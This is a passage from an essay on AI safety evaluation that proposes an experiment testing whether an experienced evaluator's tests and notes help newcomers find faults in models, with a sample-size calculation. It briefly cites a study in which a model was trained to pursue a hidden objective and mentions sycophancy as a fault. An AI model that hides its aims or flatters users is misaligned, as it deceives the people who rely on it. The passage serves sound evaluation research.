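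A skill should also specify when it applies. Jiang and colleagues include this in their definition of a skill, along with a stopping condition, and they count retirement as a stage in its life cycle. Li and colleagues want authors to state what resources a procedure needs and to give a simpler alternative. For instance, a safety team's note on sycophancy could record whether the problem depended on ChatGPT's memory being on.

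The most useful test of a note is to run the same task with and without it, on cases other than the one it came from. This would have shown that the answer key was useless on any other case. It would not settle a dispute over whether a reply is flattering, because somebody would still have to judge the replies. Two experienced testers could grade them without knowing which came from an agent that had the note. Grading this way is slow, so a team would do better to write five notes a week than 50 that it can't test.

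### An experiment with newcomers

All the results above come from agents. None of these studies measured whether a person new to AI safety does better work with a departed expert's tests and notes, though a fairly ordinary experiment could.

The organisers would recruit people who know machine learning well but have never tested a model for safety, and randomly assign them to three groups, each with a week to prepare. The first group would have only public documentation. The second would also have an experienced team's tests, skills, incident records and transcripts. The third would have the public documentation and spend the week working beside an experienced evaluator.

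Each newcomer would then examine twelve models, eight with a serious fault and four without. They would have half a day per model to describe any fault they found and produce conversations that demonstrated it. Judges would score the reports without knowing who had written them. Without the four sound models, someone who reported a fault every time would get full marks, even though a real launch team would soon stop listening to them.

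The organisers should freeze the tools before they choose the faults, as Lei and colleagues froze their agents' skills. They could include a few faults that the experienced team had already recorded, to confirm that the regression tests work. The important score would come from faults that appear nowhere in the tests or notes.

Researchers already know how to make such models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and three of the four teams that looked for it found it. But the teams differed in their access to the model and its training data, and the study was not designed to compare newcomers with and without an expert's tools. Deliberate faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones. AI companies could help by confidentially sharing some models whose failures they discovered before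 launch and never published.

The experiment would need more people than most studies of safety researchers. Suppose newcomers with only public documentation find 40% of the unfamiliar faults, and the tools raise this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

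independent verdicts, which is 94 here. Eight verdicts by the same person aren't independent, because some people are simply better at this. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the number of verdicts rises by a factor of 2.4 (1 + 7 × 0.2), to about 226. That means 29 people in each group, or 87 altogether, if all eight faults are unfamiliar ones. Adding recorded faults would mean either more models or more people. With a week of preparation and six days of testing each, the newcomers would spend about 960 working days on it, roughly four years of one person's time. A large AI company could afford this easily, and a non-profit probably couldn't.

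A study of this size could show that the tools are much better than nothing, but not that they are as good as an experienced colleague. To detect a difference between 50% and 60%, the organisers would need about 115 people in each group. They would also need a good variety of faults, since a result based on the same eight would be weak evidence about any others.

If the tools helped newcomers find only the recorded faults, a company would have good reason to keep its regression tests and pay for long handovers as well. If newcomers with the tools found nearly as many unfamiliar faults as those who had worked with an expert, losing an evaluator would matter less than people fear. The tools could also do harm if newcomers ran the stored tests, saw that the model had passed and stopped looking. They would then find fewer unfamiliar faults than people given no tests.

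The organisers could repeat the experiment a year later with new recruits and newer models but unchanged tools. Any drop in the tools' usefulness would give a first estimate of how quickly an expert's tests and notes go out of date when nobody maintains them.
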